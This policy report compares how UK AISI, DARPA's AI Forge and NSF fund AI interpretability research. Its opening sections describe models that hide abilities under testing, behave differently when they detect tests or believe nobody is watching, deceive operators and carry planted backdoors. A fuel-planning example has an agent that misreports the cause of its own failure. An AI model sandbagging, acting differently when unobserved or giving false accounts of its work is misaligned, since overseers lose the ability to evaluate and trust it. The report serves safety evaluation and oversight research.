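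Steering might also bring out abilities that a sandbagging model is hiding. Developers deliberately remove some models' harm-avoidance training so that testers can measure what the models know about chemical or biological weapons. Such a model may still refuse some questions, which would lead testers to underestimate its knowledge. Steering could remove the remaining refusals.

AISI is also interested in editing a model's beliefs, for instance making it "believe" that nobody is watching, to provoke behaviour that is hard to bring out with ordinary prompts. A reasonable objection to all such experiments is that if researchers push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, the intervention may cause any misbehaviour they see. One of AISI's proposals partly avoids this problem by changing the prompt instead of the network. Researchers would search for a wording that keeps the content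 of a test question but produces less of the activity linked to recognising a test, then run the model as normal.

AISI admits that none of the early work on interventions has produced a reliable, central technique.

### Eliciting bad contexts

The fourth group has a single problem, which AISI researchers call eliciting bad contexts and which also appears in the 2025 agenda. They ask whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct contexts in which it might behave maliciously. A context is all the input a model has when it acts, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened.

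A coding agent might write clean code in every test but insert a security hole if it came across a file suggesting that it was working on a bank's live systems and that no one would review the code. Researchers only have to produce that file to elicit the bad context, whereas reverse-engineering the agent would require them to explain everything it does, including how it writes code and follows instructions.

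AISI's questions suggest how researchers might do this. They could start with the agent's activity during one harmless task and look for changes to that activity that bring out malicious behaviour. They could then search for a text that produces the changed activity on its own. Finally, they would give the agent that text and watch what it does.

This last step makes the problem manageable. An explanation of a whole network is very hard to check, but evaluators can test a suspected bad context by seeing whether it produces the bad behaviour. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because the agent may be safe or the method may be poor. Before relying on a negative result, evaluators would want to try the method on agents that someone else had secretly trained to misbehave. AISI's Alignment Team recommends a similar test for alignment methods, in which a red team gives a model bad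 goals and researchers who do not know the red team's method try to train them away.

Developers could also use the contexts a good method finds to build training data that looks more like the situations a model will encounter after release, which would support the third claim in the safety case for debate. Researchers can divide the work, with one group looking for bad contexts while another designs the debate game on the assumption that the first will succeed.

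The Institute's Alignment Team suggests that singular learning theory might help researchers work out what change in the training data would produce a particular change in behaviour. This would be another alternative to interpretability, since it would let researchers locate the danger without decoding the network.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

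The agenda published later that year fits this description. It has a section on criminal misuse, on which AISI works with the Home Office and law enforcement, and it emphasises links with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. It has no section on bias, so an audit like Tripathy and Buckmann's would fall outside AISI's priorities, even though AISI's researchers are interested in some of the same techniques.

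The interpretability work on deception seems to have continued under the new name. AISI's researchers had already described the problem of eliciting bad contexts in January 2025, and they kept it in the agenda and in the Alignment Project. A model that deceives its operators is as much a security problem as a safety problem, so the subject needed little relabelling. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants to the fund: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. These are the standard control and alignment questions in slightly different words. The agenda does not give a budget for each area, so it would not show whether staff or money had moved from alignment to work on hacking and crime.

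### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project started with over £15 million. AISI opened it to applicants on 30 July 2025 and gave them six weeks to apply, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

By the first awards in February 2026, new backers had brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, the most of any new backer whose amount the government disclosed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

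The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants, about one in thirteen of the original applications. The funded projects are in eight countries. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

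British public money comes from AISI and two research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. AISI also lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among the backers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The philanthropic and investment backers include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Safe AI Fund.

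At the launch, CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research charity that handles Canada's share, announced that Amazon would provide up to £5 million in cloud computing credits in addition to the grants. The credits matter for interpretability because white-box experiments on large models need more computing power than most university departments can afford.

Companies that help fund research into whether models like theirs are dangerous have an interest in its findings. OpenAI describes its grant as support for independent work and for approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies. The review process gives some protection against donors' influence, but how much depends on who sat on the board.

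My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one of eleven research areas in the fund's call for proposals. The others include cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and benchmark design. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it chose areas because it thought the AI safety community underrated them. Mechanistic interpretability was already popular among safety researchers, so it was unlikely to dominate the awards. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund for pursuing provable guarantees, which also suggests that it leans towards theory.

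AISI's announcement of the awards gives no total for each area. If a project counts as interpretability when its public description mentions examining or changing a model's internals, one of eleven awards that AISI and the winners' institutions have described qualifies. The eleven are not a random sample, since AISI chose three to show the range of the portfolio and institutions publicised the others themselves, so the share among all 60 could be quite different.

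The award that clearly qualifies is a two-year grant to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, which will pay for five full-time researchers. ELLIS Institute (2026), their employer in Tübingen, describes a project on test awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The three plan to release benchmarks, probing methods, code for steering models, and recipes for training models that show the behaviour they want to study. The grant extends earlier research by Abdelnabi that AISI had already cited in its list of interpretability problems. Even this project is only partly about model internals, because it also covers benchmarks and training.

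Two other awards would count under looser rules. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This is interpretability in the broad sense, but it relies on the system's design rather than on examining a finished network. The physicist Yonatan Kahn will use simulated data from high-energy physics to test, among other things, whether models learn the quantities that produced the data. Kahn might look for those quantities inside the models, although *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) does not mention this.

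The remaining eight rely mostly on mathematics, statistics and economics:

- Brooks describes three more Canadian projects. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, another studies whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety measure, and the third estimates the probability of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.
- AISI's examples include a project by economists at Yale and MIT on the rules and incentives around AI systems, and one at Stanford on making the results of training more predictable.
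- Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system, and a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
- Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak will study how to design interactions between people and AI, according to the Toulouse School of Economics in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

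The project on rare failures shows why a count like this understates the competition between methods. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 is one reason to want interpretability, but the project addresses this problem with statistical tools that need no access to the model's internals. If these tools work, evaluators will have less need of interpretability for that form of sandbagging, though they will need it just as much for a model that recognises the test.

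When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a notice posted later, states that applications are closed and that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but it describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, an average of about £450,000 a project, so the fund may have run out of money.

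AISI also has smaller schemes. According to its *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, and an earlier programme supported 20 projects on risks to society's wider systems. The Challenge Fund accepted proposals outside its listed priorities, so a team developing a lie detector could have applied, but the fund's largest grant was a fifth of what the Alignment Project could offer.

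## The US AI Action Plan and interpretability as national security

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wanted interpretability because the United States could make fuller use of AI in defence if people understood it better. AISI, by contrast, examines the internals of models mainly to find out whether they are dangerous. The plan's main result in interpretability is AI Forge, the research programme that DARPA and NSF developed together.

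### What the plan asked for

The plan has a single item on interpretability, control and robustness, in which the White House says that technologists know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake.

Predicting how a system will behave does not always require explaining it, though the plan's argument moves quickly from explanation to prediction. An army can predict how often a type of shell will fail by firing a few thousand of them, without explaining any of the failures. This works less well for a general-purpose model, which will be used in situations that no test covered and may behave differently when it detects a test. The plan's case for interpretability is therefore strongest for systems whose behaviour is hardest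 to predict from tests.

The White House recommended three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with NSF and CAISI.
- The government should give these subjects priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending.
- The defence, energy and homeland security departments should organise a hackathon with CAISI, NSF and universities, in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

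The item sets no budget for any of them. It is written for people who want to use the system and need to understand it, and it offers nothing to people like the refused borrower, whose right to an explanation is central to European law.

The plan has a separate item, "Advance the Science of AI", for theoretical, computational and experimental research that could lead to new kinds of AI with greater capabilities. The White House also wants "fundamental" breakthroughs in interpretability, so both this item and the interpretability one include basic research. They differ in purpose, with one meant to make AI more capable and the other to make capable AI usable. A study of how neural networks form concepts might serve both purposes, but researchers would have to justify it differently under each heading.

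### What agencies had done by December 2026

DARPA held a workshop for the new programme in January 2026, published a research agenda in June and opened the first funding round that summer.

The research plan had made less progress. The government asked the public for ideas in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing, lists that request as the only step towards the plan. The briefing does not mention the hackathon, and neither do DARPA's and NSF's announcements of AI Forge. The DARPA-led programme is therefore the only one of the three actions that agencies have clearly carried out.

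### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST in 2023. In June 2025, four months after the British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The House Science Committee lists the six tasks that Lutnick gave it:

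- to be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and research
- to evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- to lead evaluations of American and adversaries' AI systems
- to work with other agencies on their evaluations
- to make voluntary agreements with AI companies
- to develop guidelines with NIST and ensure American dominance of international AI standards

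Most of this is testing, which a safety institute would also do. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. None of the six tasks mentions interpretability. CAISI could use it in evaluations, as AISI hopes to, but the Action Plan gave a military agency the job of developing the methods.

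The plan also made CAISI's position more secure. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 17 mentions of the centre in the plan and noted that its survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. They urged Congress to establish it in law and give it enough resources, because no statute did so at the time.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after the executive order on "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The second renaming seems to have changed even less than the first. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's primary contact for testing and collaborative research, in almost the same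 words the Commerce Department used in 2025.

### AI Forge and "operational interpretability"

DARPA invited eight leading AI companies to its January 2026 workshop, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and other government representatives. The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published on 1 June. DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities will do the research, but DARPA does not list them among those who chose the problems. It intends to update the list every six months.

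DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that military users need things that ordinary customers don't. Their AI systems may have to act faster than people can supervise them, work with old equipment, keep information within strict boundaries and pass demanding certification. Companies have little reason to work on these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, adds that universities cannot easily do the work alone either, since it requires the computing power and models that companies have. In DARPA's announcement, he describes AI Forge as a way to bridge this gap. If academics can show that an approach works, companies may invest in it.

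The programme covers AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Its goal for interpretability is to move from "explanations in routine settings" to what it calls operational interpretability. DARPA doesn't define that term in a sentence, but it sets these requirements:

- The methods work at scale, and people can verify the results.
- They suit the roles of particular users.
- They cover both a model's internal mechanisms and the behaviour of systems that users can only observe from outside.
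- Researchers measure how well they work on rigorous benchmarks that are relevant to real missions.

The purpose is to help staff understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and make informed decisions. "Operational" therefore describes how something is used, whatever the technique. A probe or a well-kept log of a system's actions could qualify if it helps an operator foresee a failure. A complete account of a network's circuits would not qualify if nobody could use it on a mission.

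### The five challenges

DARPA set five interpretability challenges for the first round:

1. **Causal methods.** Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit what it does.
2. **Black-box analysis of long failures.** Find the root cause when a system fails only after a long series of interactions, without using its internals.
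3. **Automated explanation.** Build systems that explain AI behaviour to different users, across text, images, audio and other sensor data, and check that the explanations are true.
4. **Agents.** Trace how an AI agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
5. **Evaluation of AI for science.** Judge the research of AI systems that know more than the available human experts.

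To illustrate the challenge on long failures, suppose an army brigade uses an AI agent to plan fuel deliveries during an exercise. On the second day, a staff officer uploads a spreadsheet that gives one battalion's daily fuel use as 4,000, with no unit. The officer means US gallons, but the agent assumes litres and saves that assumption in its memory. From then on, it orders about a quarter of the fuel the battalion needs. Existing stocks hide the mistake until the ninth day, when vehicles start to run out of fuel. By then the agent has taken about 400 steps, and in its latest messages it attributes the shortage to closed roads.

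The brigade rents the model from a company and has no access to its internals. Investigators could still look for the cause:

1. They collect every file, message, order and memory note in sequence, from a record that nobody can alter afterwards.
2. They restart the agent from some point in the record and let it run to day nine in a simulation. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so they do this 20 times and count the runs that end in a shortage.
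3. They repeat this from other points, halving the suspect stretch each time. About nine rounds, or 180 runs, will narrow 400 steps to one.
4. They change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

Suppose 4 of 20 runs end in a shortage when the agent starts just before reading the spreadsheet, but 19 of 20 do when it starts just after saving the note. The failure became likely when the agent wrote down the wrong unit. If the investigators correct the note and the shortages fall to 1 in 20, they have a tested explanation. If they open all the roads in the simulation and the shortages continue, they have also shown that the agent's own explanation was wrong.

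This evidence would help the army decide how much responsibility lies with the officer who left out the unit, the company whose model guessed it, and the commander who let an agent order fuel without a check. DARPA wants operators to be able to assign accountability this way and prevent similar failures.

Real cases would be harder. Halving the record works only if the risk jumps at one step, but DARPA also wants to explain failures that build up through gradual drift, with no single step as the cause. The simulation has to model drivers, weather and other units, and in a war it would also have to model an enemy. The investigation also fails if the company has replaced the model since the exercise and kept no copy.

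Researchers with access to the model's internals could take the causal approach instead. They might look for activity that represents the unit, switch it from litres to gallons, and see whether the fuel order changes. If they also learned how the model chooses a unit when none is given, they could predict which other files would mislead it before the brigade took it on an exercise, which is much harder to do by replaying one failure.

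An automated explainer would give a supply officer, a commander and an engineer different descriptions of the shortage. DARPA warns that such explainers could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and encourage people to trust the systems too much. The story about closed roads is one such narrative, and a commander might well believe it. DARPA therefore wants the explanations checked continuously, which its XAI programme did not require.

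The challenge on agents matters in this case because the mistake was in a memory note, and each later order was reasonable given that note. DARPA suggests that researchers could identify behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures or trace odd behaviour back to part of the agent's training. Such tools might detect an agent that tends to fill in missing information without telling anyone.

Evaluating AI for science fits least well under interpretability. Fuel has a clear test, which is whether the vehicles run. But if an AI system proposes a new material for drone batteries, the available experts may be unable to judge it, and a physical test may take years. DARPA wants such systems to produce evidence that others can trace and reproduce. This evidence is useful, but it mainly helps establish whether a result is right and need not explain why the system produced it.

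DARPA has since moved the challenge of checking AI systems' scientific work from interpretability to a fourth research area, AI Assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the front page of the AI Forge website, shows this change in the agenda for the programme's second round, which was in place by late November 2026. The two remaining interpretability challenges are to predict emerging failures and to establish "causal accountability" for them. Researchers might still use automated explanation or study agents under these headings, but neither subject has its own challenge. The new agenda treats interpretability as a way to deal with failure, which is a narrower aim than making AI systems understandable.

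### How a university applies

DARPA calls the funded projects Project Ventures. Its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, announced that DARPA would make several awards a year, each providing between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher" for up to one year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

The rules for the first round were tighter. They appear in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, by the company that runs the programme's website. A project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Computing was extra and had no fixed limit, but applicants had to justify their estimates. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, runs the selection in stages:

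1. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge.
2. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. The council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one abstract per round across all research areas. If it sends several, reviewers read only the first valid one. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness must therefore choose between them before outside experts see their ideas. The rule spreads opportunities among universities and saves reviewers' time, but it will exclude some good projects at the largest research centres. Researchers can partly get round it by joining another university's bid, and a new round should open about every six months.

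The project leader must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including commercially.

DARPA promises researchers access to advanced models as well as computing power. In the first round, this meant cloud services and model credits. A team that receives only ordinary credits can study a company's model only through its outputs. Teams working on causal methods may therefore have to use open models and hope that their findings also apply to the systems the military buys.

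DARPA had not announced any awards by late November 2026. In August, the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active Project Ventures. In late November, the front page still gave 23 October as the release date for a new schedule and listed no first-round winners.

Neither DARPA nor NSF has given a total budget in its announcements. If "several" awards means about six a year, they would cost roughly $9 million a year plus computing at the first-round limit of $1.5 million each. If a third of the projects were on interpretability, the field would receive about $3 million of that. DARPA could plan for more, since its original range went up to $3 million or higher per project. But nothing published so far points to a very large programme.

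### Why advocates want public money

Several American policy groups had argued that the government should pay for interpretability because companies would not do enough of it. One was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that advised the White House on its research plan. *Securing America's AI Future* (CNAS, 2025) put private American investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure, but argued that research without a commercial incentive would remain underfunded. CNAS asked federal agencies to support high-risk projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. Like the White House, it worried that a lack of interpretability creates operational risks and discourages public bodies from adopting AI.

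The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published a more detailed proposal, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The proposal calls interpretability a subfield of AI safety but justifies it largely by national advantage. It cites an industry forecast that reliable understanding of models' internals could take five to ten years, and another forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems it doesn't understand and falling behind rivals who use them.

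The memo gives three examples of how interpretability could make models more dependable. Developers could correct outdated facts, such as a changed alliance, without damaging the model's other knowledge. They could make a model forget secrets memorised from its training data. They could also learn why certain prompts, which they now find mostly by trial and error, get past a model's safeguards. Methods for editing facts and removing knowledge already exist, but they tend to make the model worse at other things. A better understanding of how models store knowledge might reduce that damage.

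It then makes three recommendations:

- The government should name interpretability a strategic priority in the national research plan and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful products.
- Agencies should make research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix security flaws in AI systems.
- Federal buyers should prefer interpretable systems, for instance by counting a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids.

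The Action Plan gives interpretability the priority that the first recommendation called for, and AI Forge brings agencies and companies together, although universities do the research. The plan does not adopt the idea of favouring interpretable systems in procurement, and its procurement item instead concerns ideological bias in language models. Such a preference would be hard to apply now, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes, because there is no recognised way to rank systems by interpretability. A poor ranking could reward the company with the most persuasive explanations.

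None of these groups gives a figure for what companies spend on interpretability, so they infer underfunding from companies' incentives rather than from a measured shortfall. The Federation of American Scientists itself cites several recent advances by the companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies have good commercial reasons to find out why a chatbot misbehaves.

Companies have less incentive to solve some of the problems in AI Forge. A company that sells a model can inspect the model's internals itself, and it gains little from giving customers a tool that traces failures back to the model. In the fuel example, the army would want that tool, but the supplier might prefer that nobody sold it. A military certifier also needs evidence in a form that few private customers demand. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for these problems than for interpretability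 as a whole.

IAPS took a similar view soon after the plan came out. Its researcher Joe O'Brien welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to include subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions among several AI agents. AI Forge does cover groups of agents, though under adversarial robustness. Jenny Marron, the institute's policy director, had the more basic concern that agencies would have to carry out the plan after cuts to budgets and staff.

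### Whether military needs narrow the questions

A programme that defence and intelligence agencies help to design may leave out questions that matter to everyone else. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, of which 11 are defence or intelligence bodies and the other two are NSF and CAISI. The programme is mainly meant to inform operators and certifying officials. A team studying whether people who are refused loans understand the explanations they receive would struggle to fit its project to any of the challenges.

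DARPA replies that its findings can benefit the whole field, and the open-source rule partly supports this. Most of the technical problems also arise outside defence. A supermarket chain, for example, could use the same method as the brigade to find out why an agent had ordered too little milk. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF claims more broadly that the programme will benefit national security and, ultimately, all Americans. Defenders can add that NSF has civilian grants for other questions, but that argument depends on whether those grants survive the cuts that Korpan criticised.

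The timetable may restrict researchers more than the military purpose does. A team has 12 months to produce something it can demonstrate to the council. That suits building a tool for replaying failures, but not open-ended research into whether different networks represent deception in the same way. Although DARPA describes the work as foundational, the deadline would probably lead a careful team to propose something it already partly knows how to do.

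The companies' influence is a further concern. They helped choose the problems, and researchers may depend on them for models. DARPA tells companies that joining will improve their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how others verify AI systems. A company could use that influence to steer research away from tests its models would fail. But outsiders can't study the most advanced models without the companies' cooperation, and a programme that excluded them might produce methods that work only on weaker systems.

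### Who can lead a project

The citizenship rule excludes many people who do this research in American universities. A professor on a temporary work visa cannot lead or co-lead a project. In its June request, DARPA expected to limit all key research roles to citizens and permanent residents. The first-round rules were looser and let H-1B visa holders serve as faculty researchers or technical leads. They could direct much of the science, but someone else would have to be the official lead and present the project on Pitch Day.

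According to GovSignals, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before taking part in the pitch phase. Foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers may join on these terms, but a university short of time might find it easier to leave them out.

One reason to restrict who can lead AI Forge projects is that leaders learn things that never appear in the published results, such as which weaknesses worry military agencies and how companies' unreleased models behave. That justifies vetting people with access to such information, but it does not obviously justify barring a vetted researcher from leading a project that never uses it. A weaker argument is that the government should know who works on a national security programme. This would be more convincing if the results were secret, but AI Forge pays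 for fundamental research and wants teams to publish their work under open licences, so a rival government could download the finished tool.

National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot take part. Companies and other outside partners can join only through a university's bid, with Riverside Research's approval. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, has proposed direct agreements with interpretability organisations. Under the current rules, a specialist non-profit with a working method for tracing a model's decisions would first have to find a university willing to use its only abstract for that work.

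## What governments pay for under each label

Which part of government pays for interpretability matters mainly if a label such as "defence" or "safety" changes the experiments researchers run, rather than just the opening page of their proposals. In that case, a country that funds the subject through its military will learn different things from one that funds it through a safety institute. Comparing AISI and AI Forge is a good way to test this because each has published a detailed list of the interpretability problems it wants solved.

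### The two lists side by side

UK AISI gives 19 example problems in four groups, and DARPA set five interpretability challenges for AI Forge's first round. AISI's groups match up with DARPA's challenges as follows:

- Lie detection accounts for seven of AISI's 19 problems and has no real counterpart among the five challenges. DARPA does warn that automated explanations could become "a vector for deception", but that concerns the tool that writes the explanation, not the model it explains.
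- Interpretability for future models matches DARPA's challenges closely. AISI wants cheaper methods, and AI agents that can diagnose and debug strange behaviour inside a network. DARPA wants explanation to stop depending on experts who study one model at a time, and it wants tools that suggest testable causes when an agent misbehaves.
- Interventions on a model's internals match the challenge on causal methods, because changing the internal activity and watching the output is the main way to show that something inside a network caused a decision.
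- Eliciting bad contexts matches only in part. AISI wants to find the input that would make a model behave badly before anyone meets it by accident. DARPA's challenge on long failures begins after the accident.

DARPA also asks for explanations suited to different users, verifiable records of a system's interactions, and ways to judge AI-generated science, none of which is on AISI's list.

AISI and DARPA are both interested in AI systems that exceed human knowledge. AISI proposes tests on chess programs and biological models, and DARPA suggests using causal methods to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. A team could offer the same experiment on a protein model to AISI as preparation for superhuman AI and to DARPA as a way to make discoveries.

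DARPA puts several of AISI's interpretability problems under other headings, so comparing only what each organisation calls interpretability exaggerates their differences. AISI lists steering a model's internal activity as interpretability, while DARPA mentions it under AI control, as a way to correct an agent while it works. DARPA's control heading also covers tests for deception, and agents that notice they are being tested. Under adversarial robustness, DARPA asks for tests that reveal a hidden backdoor in a model even if nobody can find the poisoned training data. This is close to AISI's problem of eliciting bad contexts, except that DARPA assumes an enemy planted the behaviour, while AISI worries that it may have arisen by itself.

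AI Forge includes most of AISI's questions about deception, though DARPA expects people to answer them largely by watching what systems do. The idea of a general lie detector based on a model's internals seems to be missing altogether.

### One project, several proposals

Suppose a team wants to build a probe that detects when an AI agent has filled in a missing fact with a guess, as the fuel-planning agent did when it assumed litres. The team would give an agent hundreds of tasks with a fact left out, record its internal activity when it guesses, and train the probe to tell guesses from facts the agent was given. This part of the work would be the same for any funder. The final tests would differ:

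- For AISI, the team would probably have to train a model to hide its guesses and see whether the probe still caught them.
- For AI Forge, it would have 12 months to show that supply officers who see the probe's warnings stop more faulty orders.
- For a science funder, it might look for the same internal pattern in several unrelated models and release the code so that others could check.
- For a bank that has to explain refusals, it might not need the probe at all, since the bank could supply the missing fact and run the application again.

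The same probe can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A probe that detects honest guesses but misses concealed ones could do well with the supply officers but fail AISI's test. One that detects both but raises so many alarms that officers start to ignore them could satisfy AISI but fail on a mission. Each team would then spend the next year fixing a different fault, so even a small difference in how a project is tested could lead the two fields to develop very differently.

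### Who applies, who chooses and what gets published

The Alignment Project and AI Forge also have different eligibility rules. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund was open to applicants of any nationality, including universities, non-profits, companies and independent researchers. The fund would usually pair independent researchers with a host organisation, and institutions could submit any number of distinct proposals. AI Forge accepts one abstract per round from each American university or military academy, and only citizens and permanent residents can lead projects. A Berlin non-profit working on lie detection could have applied to AISI, but it could not lead an AI Forge project under any research label.

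AISI researchers screened the first applications, then spent about three weeks helping each shortlisted team refine its plans, including its objectives and methods. A separate panel, which excluded the researchers who had helped write the full proposals, assessed them, and a selection board made the decisions. Some of the fund's backers could also score proposals. In AI Forge, the Governing Council chooses the winners and watches the final demonstrations, so a team that wants to please the council has a strong reason to design a project that the council can see working after a year.

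The defence programme has the more open publication policy, at least on paper. DARPA wants AI Forge teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, and it told universities that would not share intellectual property not to take part. AISI lets recipients own what they develop, takes a free licence to use it, and decides any limits on publication case by case. This is partly because the Alignment Project can also offer companies venture capital, and an investor may not want a start-up to give away its product. AISI's approach could also suit research that is dangerous to publish, such as a method for training deceptive models, but its guidance emphasises commercial secrecy.

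### Interpretability as basic science

A civilian science agency can pay for interpretability simply because nobody understands how large neural networks work. The best American example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research facility led by Northeastern University. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for it in 2024.

NDIF supports white-box research on models that are too large for most university laboratories to run easily. A model with 100 billion parameters, for example, takes up about 200 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Renting a commercial model doesn't help, because customers see only its outputs. NDIF hosts large open models on a supercomputing cluster in Illinois. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal activity to record or alter and sends it to the shared model. Many people can use the same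 copy, so they don't each have to pay for their own. The project also includes a free software library and a training programme, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NSF's announcement of the NDIF grant includes nearly every civilian reason for funding interpretability. The grant could be classified as basic science, trustworthiness or safety, depending on which speaker is quoted. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the agency's director, talked about seeing inside the black box and understanding AI's effects on society. Dilma DaSilva, who ran its computing directorate, stressed transparency and accountability. Eleni Miltsakaki, the programme director, linked the project to safety and to President Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. David Bau, the computer scientist who leads NDIF, called the workings of language models one of the most pressing mysteries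 in science and mentioned fundamental questions about cognition.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, still listed the project as active that August, with an end date of April 2028. This suggests that research can continue after the government drops one of its official reasons for funding it, but the evidence is not very strong because NSF had made the four-year award before the order was revoked.

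NSF's other main programme in this area was *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF described its aim as foundational research leading to safe and resilient systems, including autonomous and generative ones. Proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024, and the call is now archived. Cooper (2024) reported that eleven projects shared $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Interpretability could qualify if it helped to guarantee a system's safety, but so could mathematical verification or better training. A team that only wanted to find out how a network represents grammar would have had a much better case at NDIF.

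In Europe, the usual civilian heading is trustworthy AI. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme paid for the explainability network that supported Nannini and colleagues' review, and its successor, Horizon Europe, has run a call titled "Explainable and Robust AI". In China, the National Natural Science Foundation has a research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods, which covers the basic principles of deep learning, new methods and uses in science. The Chinese plan links explanation to better AI rather than to reliability, as the European call does. This makes the plan closer to the White House's goal of advancing the science of AI than to AISI's search for deception.

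NSF now uses the defence label too. It describes AI Forge in almost the same words as DARPA does, as a way to catalyse breakthroughs for national security. An American interpretability professor could therefore deal with NSF as a funder of basic research one year and as a partner of the military the next.

### What the amounts include

The table compares the main programmes with philanthropic grants. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, recommended in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records a much smaller grant to a group led by Atticus Geiger.

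| Programme | Body | Stated purpose | Amount | Period and status | Share that is interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | DARPA | Defence | About $47m listed for 2017–2019; $26m requested for 2020 | 2017–2021; finished | All, including the psychology of explanation |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, with NIST's AI centre | Defence | No total; up to $1.5m a project in the first round, plus computing | Began 2026; no active projects listed in August 2026 | Five of 15 challenges at first, now two of nine |
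| Alignment Project | AISI and partners | Safety | £27m | Awards from February 2026; closed to applicants | One of eleven research areas; money not itemised |
| NDIF | NSF | Basic science, transparency and safety | $9m announced; $6.2m committed by August 2025 | May 2024 to April 2028 | Nearly all, including computing and training |
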